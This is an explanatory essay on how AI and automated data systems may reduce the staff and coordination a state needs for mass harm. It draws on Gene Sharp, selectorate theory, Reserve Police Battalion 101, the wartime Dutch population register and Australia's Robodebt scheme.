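# How AI changes the number of people and the coordination a state needs to carry out mass harm

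## Why mass harm by a state needs many people, and what AI could change

State-directed mass harm is killing, detention, expulsion or serious deprivation that state policy inflicts on large numbers of people, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The term covers genocide and mass deportation, but also a benefits agency's wrongful taking of money from hundreds of thousands of claimants. Killing is the gravest form. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political theorist Jonathan Leader Maynard gives a range of 80 million to 200 million deaths since 1900 in organised campaigns against civilians by states and other armed groups, though he notes that the higher estimates are open to criticism. By comparison, battlefield warfare killed about 34 million soldiers in the twentieth century.

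Campaigns on that scale need many people, working time, willing cooperation and coordination between organisations. Everyone whose help a government needs can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Artificial intelligence could reduce the number of such people by doing some of the work. A ministry that can select its victims with ten analysts instead of a thousand clerks saves wages and has 990 fewer people who might object. It is hard to judge how much protection those 990 people ever gave.

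### The steps of a project and its costs

A government that wants to expel a minority of 50,000 people first has to identify them, by settling who belongs to the group and finding the records that show it. It has to locate them, because a name in an old census is of little use without a current address. Someone has to decide whom to expel, either case by case or for the whole group. Superiors have to order the expulsion, and the order has to reach the people who will carry it out. Police, guards and drivers enforce it, and throughout, ministers, lawyers and newspapers justify it to the staff and the public. These steps overlap, and their importance varies by project. A massacre needs far more force than a scheme that bills people for debts they don't owe, which may need almost none.

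The most visible part of what a state needs to carry out mass harm is the number of people and the hours they must work. Their willingness also matters, because a thousand reluctant conscripts have to be managed very differently from a thousand eager volunteers. The state also needs its agencies to coordinate. The police may need a file that the tax office holds, and a law, a habit or the office's director may keep the tax office from sharing it.

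These requirements can change independently. A shared database saves the police a request to the tax office, but the state still needs as many police on the street. A machine-made list might make staff more willing to take part, if none of them feels that he chose the names, without changing how many are needed. So a claim that AI makes repression easier is incomplete unless it specifies which requirement became easier to meet, and at which step.

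### The ruler's need for cooperation

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known account of why needing many people should restrain a government in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources: authority, the number of people who help them, those people's skills, habits of obedience and shared belief, material resources, and the means of punishment. All six depend on the cooperation of the governed. Even punishment does, because police and soldiers have to inflict it, and they too can grow slack or mutiny. Sharp added that rulers need more assistants the more extensive and detailed the control they want.

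Automation puts that last proposition in doubt. Sharp himself qualified it, writing that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many subjects disobey, how many institutions join them, and how far the rulers depend on those who refuse. Software reduces that dependence, so the clerks' refusal may matter less even if they are as brave as ever.

Sharp also set conditions for refusal to work, which people who cite him tend to leave out. He argued that scattered refusal achieves little, because a unified government can deal with isolated subjects one at a time. Refusal has to be widespread and continue despite punishment, and it usually needs independent bodies, such as churches, unions, professions and towns, to help people act together. His argument is harder to apply when the victims are a minority, because he was thinking of a population that resists its own government. A state that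 targets one person in fifty can proceed with the cooperation of the other forty-nine. Sharp conceded that loyal sections of the public often help to punish the rest.

Selectorate theory addresses the narrower question of whose support a leader needs to stay in office. The selectorate (size *S*) is everyone with some institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (size *W*) is the smallest group within it whose support keeps the leader in place. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, illustrate the effect of *W* with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it on a public good, it is worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them $100 privately, which they will prefer. If she needs a hundred, each private share falls to $10,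 and they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when she needs fifty. A leader who needs few supporters can stay in office while neglecting or even harming everyone else.

Loyalty depends on the ratio of the coalition's size, *W*, to the selectorate's size, *S*. In the model's equilibrium, a supporter who defects to a challenger has a *W/S* chance of a place in the new coalition. With a coalition of ten drawn from a selectorate of twenty, that chance is one in two. With the same ten drawn from ten thousand, it is one in a thousand, so it makes sense to stay loyal. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) point out in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* that the Soviet leadership could always find substitutes for a disloyal member, because almost any citizen had some tiny chance of rising to prominence.

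The theory is about holding office, and a clerk who compiles a register is rarely part of a winning coalition. But its point about substitutes still applies. A person's refusal matters only to the extent that others cannot or will not do the same job, and a machine that can do the job is another substitute.

Political scientists have disputed the theory on other grounds. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical technique behind its main evidence produces omitted variable bias, a distortion that occurs when an analysis leaves out a factor related to both the supposed cause and the effect. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, question whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in autocracies where no formal institution governs how power changes hands. Both are good reasons to distrust the theory's numbers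 for autocracies, but the reasoning about substitutes does not depend on those numbers.

### What refusal achieved in practice

Mass killing generally requires the support or acquiescence of substantial parts of a society over months or years, although scholars disagree about how much support is needed. Even the most powerful totalitarian regimes could not run the violence by coercion alone, which makes the need for cooperation a stronger check than it would be if terror could always secure it. Leader Maynard reports that, across research on more than a century of mass killing, only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have obeyed reluctantly on pain of death.

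This agrees with Sharp that rulers needed willing people, but its conclusion is bleak because rulers found them. Leader Maynard argues that ordinary ideas about war and policing lead leaders and their supporters to see civilians as threats or criminals, and killing them as a duty of national security. Other scholars put more weight on peer pressure, routine and strategic calculation. On any of these accounts, justifying the killing keeps enough staff willing to take part.

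The most closely studied case of refusal is Reserve Police Battalion 101, which Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992). The battalion had just under 500 men, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jewish inhabitants, set aside the men fit for labour and shoot everyone else. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped out. Others slipped away or asked for release once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided it in one of these ways. The rest shot some 1,500 people that day. By the end of its time in Poland, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

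Trapp did not punish the men who stepped out. Browning adds that no defendant in the post-war trials could document a case in which refusing to shoot unarmed civilians had brought severe punishment. The men could therefore refuse without much risk, but refusing did not change the outcome, because Trapp could use other shooters. When the killing proved hard on the men, the command changed the division of labour, and at Łomazy in August auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of it.

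All of this evidence is limited because historians study the projects that went ahead. A plan that a government drops because it expects its civil servants to refuse leaves little record. Józefów is strong evidence that individual refusal at the enforcement step can fail to stop a project that has already started, but poor evidence about how many projects the expectation of refusal has prevented.

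### The arithmetic of many hands

The worry about automation often rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that each of *n* participants has an independent chance *p* of stopping a project. The project then survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the project survives about 14% of the time with 2,000 participants and about 98% of the time with 20. On these assumptions, cutting staff by 99% turns a probable failure into a near-certain success, even though the participants are no more willing to cause harm.

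That result depends heavily on the assumption that participants act independently. In practice, they read the same newspapers, fear the same superiors and watch each other. Suppose instead that in nine projects out of ten the staff would never stop anything, while in the tenth each person has a 1% chance of doing so. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the project with 2,000 participants now survives about 90% of the time, and the one with 20 still survives about 98%. The larger staff's advantage in stopping a project shrinks from 84 percentage points to 8.

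The influence people have on each other's decisions can also help the victims. One open refusal may make the next one easier, which is why Sharp emphasized unions and churches. A large staff also has more people who might refuse first. Which effect is stronger will vary with the society and the project.

The chance that a participant stops a project depends on both the chance that they refuse and the chance that nobody can cover for them. A 0.1% chance could mean that one participant in ten refuses and one refusal in a hundred leaves a gap that no one can fill. At Józefów the refusal rate may have been above 10%, but others covered for everyone who refused. The number of participants is therefore a crude measure of protection. A government that no longer needed 1,980 replaceable clerks might remove less of the obstacle than one that no longer needed a single archivist whose signature nobody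 else could supply.

A commander can replace a man who refuses to take part, but replacing an official who has copied a list of targets and warned them does not undo the leak. The number of people involved therefore matters more for secrecy than for refusal. A project with 20 insiders is safer from exposure than one with 2,000, even if all 2,000 are replaceable.

### What happens when one step gets cheaper

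A tool seldom speeds up every part of a project equally. Suppose 100 of a project's 500 staff do the identifying. If software cuts that labour by 90%, ten people can do the work of those 100, but total staff falls only from 500 to 410, or by 18%. Even if the software eliminated the step, total staff would fall by only 20%. In computing, engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

But the 18% can understate the gain, because a government doesn't have to cut staff. If it keeps all 500 people and moves the spare ones to other steps, it can process about 22% more victims. The gain is larger still if identification was the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole project even when other steps become faster. If the other 400 people had been spending half their time waiting for names, 20 people with the new software could keep them fully busy, and those 420 people could harm twice as many victims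 as 500 did before.

Economists would call the software in this example a substitute for the clerks, because it replaces them, and a complement to the police, because it makes more of them worth employing. A shrinking records office is therefore weak evidence that a project as a whole depends on fewer people, since the project may have added more police than it lost clerks.

Two kinds of software recur in state projects of this sort. Data integration links records that separate bodies collected for separate purposes, so that an official can search them together. It mostly reduces the need for coordination. For example, the police can see tax records without asking the tax office, which then has no chance to refuse. Target generation lists or ranks the people or places on which a state will act. It reduces the labour needed to identify and locate targets, and partly automates the decision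 about whom or what to target. Neither kind of software makes arrests, but some writers argue that more capable AI could also take over enforcement, so that a ruler would need no human cooperators.

Governments usually respond to concern about such systems by pointing to human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before it takes effect. Review matters here because the reviewer is one of the people who can still refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes refusal less likely. A reviewer who approves every name still counts as a participant in the arithmetic above but has almost no chance of stopping anything. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models themselves will refuse such work.

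### What monitors and researchers have counted

The United Nations' Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, published in 2014, lists fourteen risk factors for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The fifth is the capacity to commit them. Its indicators include personnel, arms, training, money, the ability to recruit and mobilise supporters, and less tangible factors such as a culture of obedience. The framework thus treats large-scale atrocity as difficult, largely because it takes many people and resources.

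The Stimson Center's *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2022) found that the fifth risk factor on that list omits a perpetrator's capacity to track and target victims. This omission matters more if software can do some of the work that recruits do. An observer who counts militias and arms shipments would miss a government that had acquired its capacity through a database contract. The Stimson Center proposes treating investment in surveillance infrastructure as a warning sign, but cautions that lawful states buy the same equipment and that analysts should check whether institutional safeguards accompany it.

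In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study from June 2026, Sania, Ziosi and Barez compare six real systems: Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, the SlimmeCheck welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's Lavender system in Gaza, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that police use in Xinjiang, and Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-recognition system. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea through procurement, testing and rollout to oversight and current state, using journalism, audits, procurement notices, testimony and leaked screenshots. At each stage they looked for features that enable one of six characteristics of authoritarian practice.

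| Characteristic | Meaning | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other compulsion | Flock cameras in over 6,000 US cities, with links to state and national police databases |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | A 2022 Russian law on biometric data that exempts police and intelligence agencies |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist without real enforcement | Police who enter vague reasons when they search Flock's records |
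| Information control | The state monopolises information channels or monitors people invasively | Use of Moscow's metro payment system to find and detain protesters |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercion comes before any act | Arrests of past protesters in Moscow ahead of large holidays |
| Boundary control | Official categories exclude or disadvantage a group | SlimmeCheck's tendency, in testing, to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly |

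Sania and colleagues found the same kinds of enabling feature in democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, although they had expected sharp differences. Data integration and the reuse of civil records for policing were among the most common. They also found that the harm did not depend on advanced models. In Xinjiang, according to the investigations they cite, the cameras were sophisticated but simple rules determined who was detained. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six systems to be formally dismantled. City officials ended it after bias audits and after test data showed that it did worse than the existing process.

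The finding about regimes is tentative. The policy analyst Tim Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, saw a partial pattern in the same results, with information control and anticipatory repression appearing in the Chinese and Russian systems and symbolic safeguards in the American and Israeli ones. Six cases are too few to settle whether that pattern holds. The researchers also chose systems with enough English-language documentation, and they recorded features that enable abuse but left those that restrain it for later work. Their study shows how such systems can go wrong but does not estimate how often they do.

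The study says AI brings a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance at scale, but it does not measure that reduction. Its procurement stage covers how a government acquires the talent to operate a system, but the results give no staff numbers, working hours or cost per person processed. The closest figure in the results comes from a press report that Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds checking each target from Lavender. This is relevant to the quality of human review, but the study gives no earlier figure for comparison.

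For the claim about labour, the study cites an economics paper that measured a narrower effect, on police hiring. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest in China, police purchases of facial-recognition AI and police recruitment. Police departments that bought the technology hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires were desk officers. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as AI substituting for patrol officers while still requiring people to analyse its output. A fall in new hiring does not establish a dramatic fall in the labour of surveillance, since it leaves open what happened to the officers already on the force. Departments that chose to buy AI may also have differed from the others in ways that affected recruitment.

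The same paper has better evidence that the technology worked for its buyers. Certain weather makes protest more likely, and Beraja and colleagues used this to compare prefectures facing a similar push towards unrest. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other branches of local government made no detectable difference either, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run prefectures simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. The outcome in all these comparisons is the number of protests and similar events, and the paper doesn't report how many officers it took to prevent each one.

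## The population register in the occupied Netherlands, 1940–1945

Governments could reduce the labour of finding people long before they had computers. In the 1930s Dutch officials built an unusually complete paper register of the population for ordinary administration. After Germany invaded in May 1940, the occupiers used it to identify about 140,000 Jews in a population of around 9 million. Roughly three quarters of them did not survive, the highest share in western Europe. Historians still disagree about how much the register contributed to this.

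### From household books to a list of Jews

Dutch municipalities had kept continuous registers of their residents since 1850. The early registers were books with a double page for each household. They already recorded each person's religion, date of birth, marital status and occupation, according to the International Institute of Social History. Family cards later replaced the books, and from 1939 every resident had a personal card. The Dutch genealogy centre CBG says this card listed parents, partners, children, occupation, nationality, religion and addresses. Municipalities updated the register when people moved, whereas a ten-yearly census shows only where they lived on one day.

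H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, and Jacob Lentz, the inspector of population registers, were proud of the system. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936), they called it a collection of "paper people" who stood in for the real ones whenever the authorities wanted information. But the cards stayed in the town halls, so anyone who wanted a national list of one religious group would have had to search every municipality's cabinets.

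Under the occupation, Lentz designed an identity card that everyone aged 15 or over had to carry. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and, for Jews, a large black J. *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, a short news account in the Dutch digital library DBNL, describes a background ink that vanished under a quartz lamp and lettering that was highly sensitive to the solvent acetone. Lentz also set up a central registry of the cards. *Identity Cards and Forgeries*, a National Holocaust Museum exhibition about his work, explains that officials could use this registry to check whether a card was genuine.

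In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German civil administration, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Marnix Croes, 2006) reports that almost no one refused. Municipal clerks copied the answers onto the population cards. According to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, they also attached a tab marked J or B (for "bastard Jew") so that they could find those cards quickly. They sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague, which produced two copies of a card catalogue of Jews. One copy went to the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, the German office that selected people for deportation.

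The registration added ancestry to the records officials already held. A population card showed a person's own religion, but the German definition of a Jew depended on grandparents and so included thousands of people who belonged to no congregation. By late August 1941 the catalogue had 160,820 entries, 140,552 of them for people the Germans classed as full Jews. Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended it to all branches of the administration, police and judiciary as a "tool". He pointed out that its link to the municipal registers would keep addresses current, and that officials had ruled on doubtful cases instead of relying only on what people declared.

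### The steps that became cheaper

The register reduced the labour of identifying and locating victims, but the work was still slow. Croes found that the inspectorate needed several months to produce the catalogue, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans made Jewish leaders administer their own community. Rather than wait, the German security police ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents, and did so again in 1942. Either way, the Germans depended on Dutch local officials to do the paperwork.

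From July 1942 the Zentralstelle used the catalogue to draw up deportation lists. According to the Arolsen Archives' *Index card from the Jewish Council card file in Amsterdam*, the Jewish Council received each list the day before the people on it had to report, and could strike off, for a time, those it considered indispensable. The others had to go to the transit camp at Westerbork. As long as people obeyed the summons, accurate addresses and letters replaced much of the police work of rounding them up.

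Croes found that from September 1942 about half of the Jews the Germans summoned did not appear, although they knew that the punishment could be Mauthausen, a concentration camp where death was almost certain. Police then had to fetch them from their homes. The register also helped with this, but it was little use for finding people who had hidden with strangers. In Amsterdam, branches of the Dutch police arrested about 6,000 Jews, and the Kolonne Henneicke, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties, caught about 8,370 more, or about 155 per member. Betrayal by other Dutch people was common, though nobody knows its scale.

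The Dutch and German railways carried about 107,000 people from the Netherlands in more than 93 transports, most of them to Auschwitz-Birkenau and Sobibor. The trains needed drivers and guards, and card indexes did not reduce the number required.

### Where punched cards came in

A punched card records each fact about a person as a hole in a set position, so a machine can sort and count thousands of cards. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's Hollerith machines enabled the Nazis to identify and locate Jews quickly, and that this helps explain why deportations were much more complete in the Netherlands than in France. In *Was IBM Good For the Jews?* (2001), the historian Saul Friedländer accepted that the Dutch used the machines widely to register people, including Jews, in the census. But he rejected Black's explanation because deportations from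 France fell far more heavily on foreign Jews than on French ones, and a shortage of sorted cards should have protected both groups.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* gives the machines an even smaller role. On its account, the Germans and their collaborators found people through paper records and local knowledge. They used punched cards for census totals and, from 1942, to track concentration-camp prisoners' occupational skills. About three quarters of the six million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where the technology was largely absent. Black concedes in his introduction that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. Ginsburg (2006), in *Edwin Black; IBM and the Holocaust*, contrasts this with Black's claim that the company's help was indispensable.

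Croes's description of the catalogue is also evidence against a large role for machines in the Netherlands, because typists made the catalogue from paper forms. Tabulating machines may well have counted Jews by town or occupation, but there is little evidence that they supplied the names for the deportation lists.

### Why so many Dutch Jews died

The register's reputation comes from comparing the Netherlands with Belgium and France. The figures below are from Croes, and the dates of the registers are from Methorst and Lentz.

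| Country | Jewish population | Share killed | German occupation government | Population register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% | Civil, with a strong SS and Nazi Party presence | Since 1850 |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | 40% | Military | Since 1847 |
| France | about 320,000 | 25% | Military, alongside the Vichy government | None |

In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson list ten cases in which population data contributed to grave abuses or statistical officials tried to extend a system that was likely to do so. A list of names is the most dangerous kind of data, but counts for small areas can be enough to enable abuse. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps that showed how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army remove and intern them. Seltzer and Anderson argue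 that persecutors work less efficiently without such data and that some people may survive as a result, but they do not argue that data cause persecution.

On the Dutch case, they cite the death rate, how much German officials valued the register, and a lower death rate among Jewish refugees, which they think is best explained by refugees avoiding registration. None of this evidence is strong. Wimmer praised the catalogue in 1941, before the deportations began, so his praise shows only what he intended it for. As for the refugees, Croes found no difference nationwide in survival between German and Dutch Jews. His data cannot settle the point, because they come from registration lists and would omit anyone who had avoided registering. However, some 14,500 German Jews did register.

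Historians have offered several other explanations for the Dutch death rate. Hans Blom pointed to the civil administration, whose leading officials were committed Nazis and pursued the deportations with more unity than the army did in Belgium and France. He also noted that the Netherlands has few forests to hide in and borders only Germany, Belgium and the sea. Yet Blom put most weight on the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, including the register and the identity card. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller emphasised how the deportations were organised. In Belgium, early German violence drove Jews into hiding, where Jewish and non-Jewish networks helped them. In the Netherlands, the Germans relied more on deception, and large resistance organisations formed only around May 1943, when most of the victims were already dead.

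Croes objected that all these accounts explain a national average and ignore large local differences. He and Peter Tammes compared wartime lists of Jewish residents with a memorial book of the dead and calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities. About 64% survived in Tilburg, 52% in Enschede, 25% in Amsterdam and 12% in Winschoten. NL Times reported that later researchers found only 111 survivors among 1,142 Jewish residents of five municipalities in the province of Groningen.

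Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, so registration cannot explain the differences in survival between municipalities. Croes also concludes that it cannot explain the low national survival rate, but this does not follow. If complete registration had cut every person's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, survival would have fallen by the same amount in every municipality, and his comparison would not detect the effect. His figures do show that registration did not make death certain, since more than half of the registered Jews in Tilburg and Enschede survived.

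The differences also suggest where people's willingness still mattered. Among the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, but a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. This may mean that the paperwork went ahead whoever was in charge, while arrests depended on how hard the police tried. However, Croes and Tammes counted policemen as pro-German if they lost their jobs after the war because of their wartime conduct or attitude, so a force might have been rated more pro-German because it had arrested many Jews.

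Croes suggests that the hunt for Jews in hiding may explain the high death rate in the Netherlands. At least 12,000 of them fell into German hands there, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. In the province of Utrecht, where loosely supervised Dutch detectives did most of the hunting and started late, 51% of Jews survived.

The register surely saved the occupiers time and staff in drawing up the lists, but nobody has isolated its effect on the number of deaths, and the surviving evidence probably does not allow it. Every Dutch municipality registered its Jews and almost everyone complied, so there is no unregistered group to compare them with. Comparing countries does not isolate the effect either, because they differ in too many other ways. Belgium also had a population register, although Blom considered it less efficient. Denmark had kept one since 1924, and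 nearly all Danish Jews survived because most of them escaped by boat to Sweden.

### Attempts to keep records from the occupiers

On 27 March 1943 a resistance group that included the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry in police uniforms, sedated the guards and set off explosives among the cards. They destroyed an estimated 15 per cent of the records. The Germans executed twelve of those involved. By then most of the Jews who would die had been sent to the camps, and there were two other copies of the catalogue of Jews. The attack probably did more to help people with false papers, because officials could no longer check forged cards against the destroyed records.

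Those forged papers were an effective defence, despite Lentz's precautions. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who worked for the Dutch resistance, filled in blank cards, swapped photographs and altered details. The National Holocaust Museum credits her with saving hundreds of lives. A forged card helped when a policeman stopped someone in the street, regardless of what the catalogue in The Hague contained.

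The best-known obstruction in France came from inside the administration. René Carmille, an army comptroller and enthusiast for punched cards, headed the Vichy government's statistical service and offered to process a census of Jews. The journalist Timandra Harkness, in a 2025 book extract, recounts that about 140,000 census forms began to reach him in 1942, but that he had not produced a complete register by early 1944. The Gestapo arrested him that February, and he died in Dachau in January 1945. According to a popular but unproven story, he rigged the machines so they could never punch column 11, which recorded who was Jewish.

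Seltzer and Anderson judge Carmille more harshly, placing him among the statisticians who used the occupation to propose vast new collections of data and so exposed vulnerable people to further risk. His service built a national file with a 13-digit number for each person, and it recorded changes of address, which helped the police. Its slow checks also delayed the new French identity cards by months. Errors and scarce equipment caused some of that delay, which makes it hard to tell whether any of it was sabotage.

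Whatever Carmille's motives, the Germans never obtained a machine-sorted register of Jews from him. He was hard to replace because he controlled the machines, whereas a colleague could take over a clerk's typing. But the Paris police could still get names from their own card index. *French Bureaucrats and Anti-Jewish Persecution* (2019) identifies the police prefecture's "Jewish service", which kept that index, as the main institution for monitoring Jews in the Paris region. No one can say how many people Carmille's obstruction saved.

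### Destroying the data, or never collecting it

After the liberation the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms, and in April 1946 it told municipalities to send in the population cards marked with a J to be destroyed as well. Most of the lists that municipalities had made for the German police survived because many town halls had kept copies, and Croes's research depends on these lists. Destroying records can prevent further misuse only if every copy is destroyed, and it also removes evidence of who took part in the original misuse.

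Seltzer and Anderson argue that the ultimate safeguard is never to gather or keep data that link a person to a vulnerable group. They report that the Dutch removed religion from the census and the register soon after the war, although Dutch censuses asked about religion until 1971. A French law of 1978 restricted computer storage of data on people's racial origins, opinions and union membership. Seltzer and Anderson acknowledge that officials cannot always predict which facts a future persecutor will want, since some regimes have targeted city dwellers or the educated. They also acknowledge that minority groups often want the state to count them, because programmes against discrimination rely on the figures.

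The Dutch case also suggests that leaving religion off the population cards would have given Jews only limited protection. Seyss-Inquart could still have ordered Jews to register, and most would probably have complied. The occupiers would have lost a way to catch false declarations, but they would still have had everyone's current address, which few people consider sensitive and a town hall can hardly do without.

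Seltzer and Anderson therefore look for ways to make existing data harder to misuse. Legal promises of confidentiality are fragile. In both world wars, Congress set aside those that protected the US census. The Netherlands has deliberately kept its population register decentralised, so that no single office holds all the records. This protects people only while the records are hard to combine, and linked databases have made that much easier.

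## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2019

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to demand money from current and former welfare recipients. The scheme combined records that two agencies had collected for different purposes. The tax office had records of people's annual earnings, and the welfare agency had records of the income they reported each fortnight. The software compared the figures and divided the annual one into equal fortnightly amounts, which requires no machine learning. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people.

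The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. She heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. In her overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls the scheme "crude and cruel" and describes how ministers and officials kept it going for years after they had reason to stop.

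### From an officer's check to an automatic debt

The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had matched its records against tax data on wages since 2004. The matching produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Richard Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 of these discrepancies, so it chose the ones with the highest risk.

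A compliance officer then worked through each file, asking the recipient for payslips and, if that failed, using legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer used these records to calculate, fortnight by fortnight, whether Centrelink had paid too much. Departmental guidelines allowed officers to average an annual wage only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The guidelines also warned that averaging could give a wrong answer if someone had worked for part of the year or had an uneven income.

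The need for an officer's inquiry limited how many discrepancies the department could pursue. Computers already did the matching, and since 2010–11 the department had been storing discrepancies that nobody had time to examine. In early 2015 officials proposed to work through the backlog, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

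The department changed the rules before it had the software. From July 2015, officers stopped asking employers for records. If a recipient gave no reply or an incomplete one, the officer averaged the tax figure and raised a debt. The online system began a year later with about 1,000 recipients, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week.

| | Manual review, until mid-2015 | Interim process, from July 2015 | Online system, from July 2016 |
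|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who had to find missing wage records | The officer, from the employer if necessary | The recipient | The recipient |
| When the department averaged income | As a last resort | After no reply or an incomplete one | After no reply, an incomplete one, or acceptance of the tax figure |
| Who calculated the debt | An officer | An officer | Software, with officers for some disputed cases |

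The planned caseload for 2016–17 was about 39 times the old one. The often-quoted rise from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week compares completed investigations with letters, not all of which led to a debt. Software explains only part of the increase, since officers working by hand got through 100,000 cases once they no longer had to establish what people had actually earned. It is unclear how many more officers the department used in that year, so the labour saved per case is also unclear.

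The new rules moved the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to find evidence that they did not owe money or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. Glenn observed that the project had moved complex fact-finding and data entry from the department to the individual. Hundreds of thousands of unpaid people therefore had to do much of the work that the department used to do. They could not force employers to hand over records, and some of the employers had closed. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's own website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months.

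Officials could have predicted from a 2015 pilot how many people would fail to meet this burden. Only 40% of recipients made contact after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure, so about 80% of cases rested on tax data. When the department launched the online system, it left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those whose cases had gone through the system.

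### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases most working-age benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help when they need it. The tax data Robodebt used usually gave only an annual total. The scheme assumed that people had earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period their employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year.

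Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. She reports everything correctly. The software averages her A$26,000 income over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, and so calculates that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight she spent on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A recipient with no income would be entitled to the full A$500 and owe nothing. If the software wrongly attributed A$1,000 of income a fortnight to her, it would calculate her entitlement as A$50 and the overpayment as A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt would come to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would raise the bill to A$6,435.

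One complaint that Glenn investigated closely resembles this example. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The online system showed him his annual income, and he confirmed it because it was correct. He then received a demand for A$3,777.43, which the department reduced to zero after he gave it more information. Another complainant's debt fell from A$5,874.53 to zero, and four more fell by between 79% and 88%.

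People who complain to an ombudsman are unlikely to be typical, and averaging could also understate a debt. If someone hid a few weeks' wages while on benefits and earned nothing else that year, averaging might have spread most of those wages over fortnights when they received no benefit. The department never modelled how often it demanded too much or too little. But averaging was bound to be inaccurate for people with irregular work, who are common among welfare recipients. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

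### The staff the scheme still needed

The designers wanted to reduce or, if possible, eliminate human involvement in the department's work. They took officers out of most decisions, but then had to hire people to deal with the results. The royal commission called the online component "an abject failure" that forced the department to hire many staff on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries. HR Career's *New recruits for robo-debt response* reported a plan for up to 1,000 labour-hire workers in debt recovery and compliance, on top of a workforce of 34,000. The government also paid private debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond.

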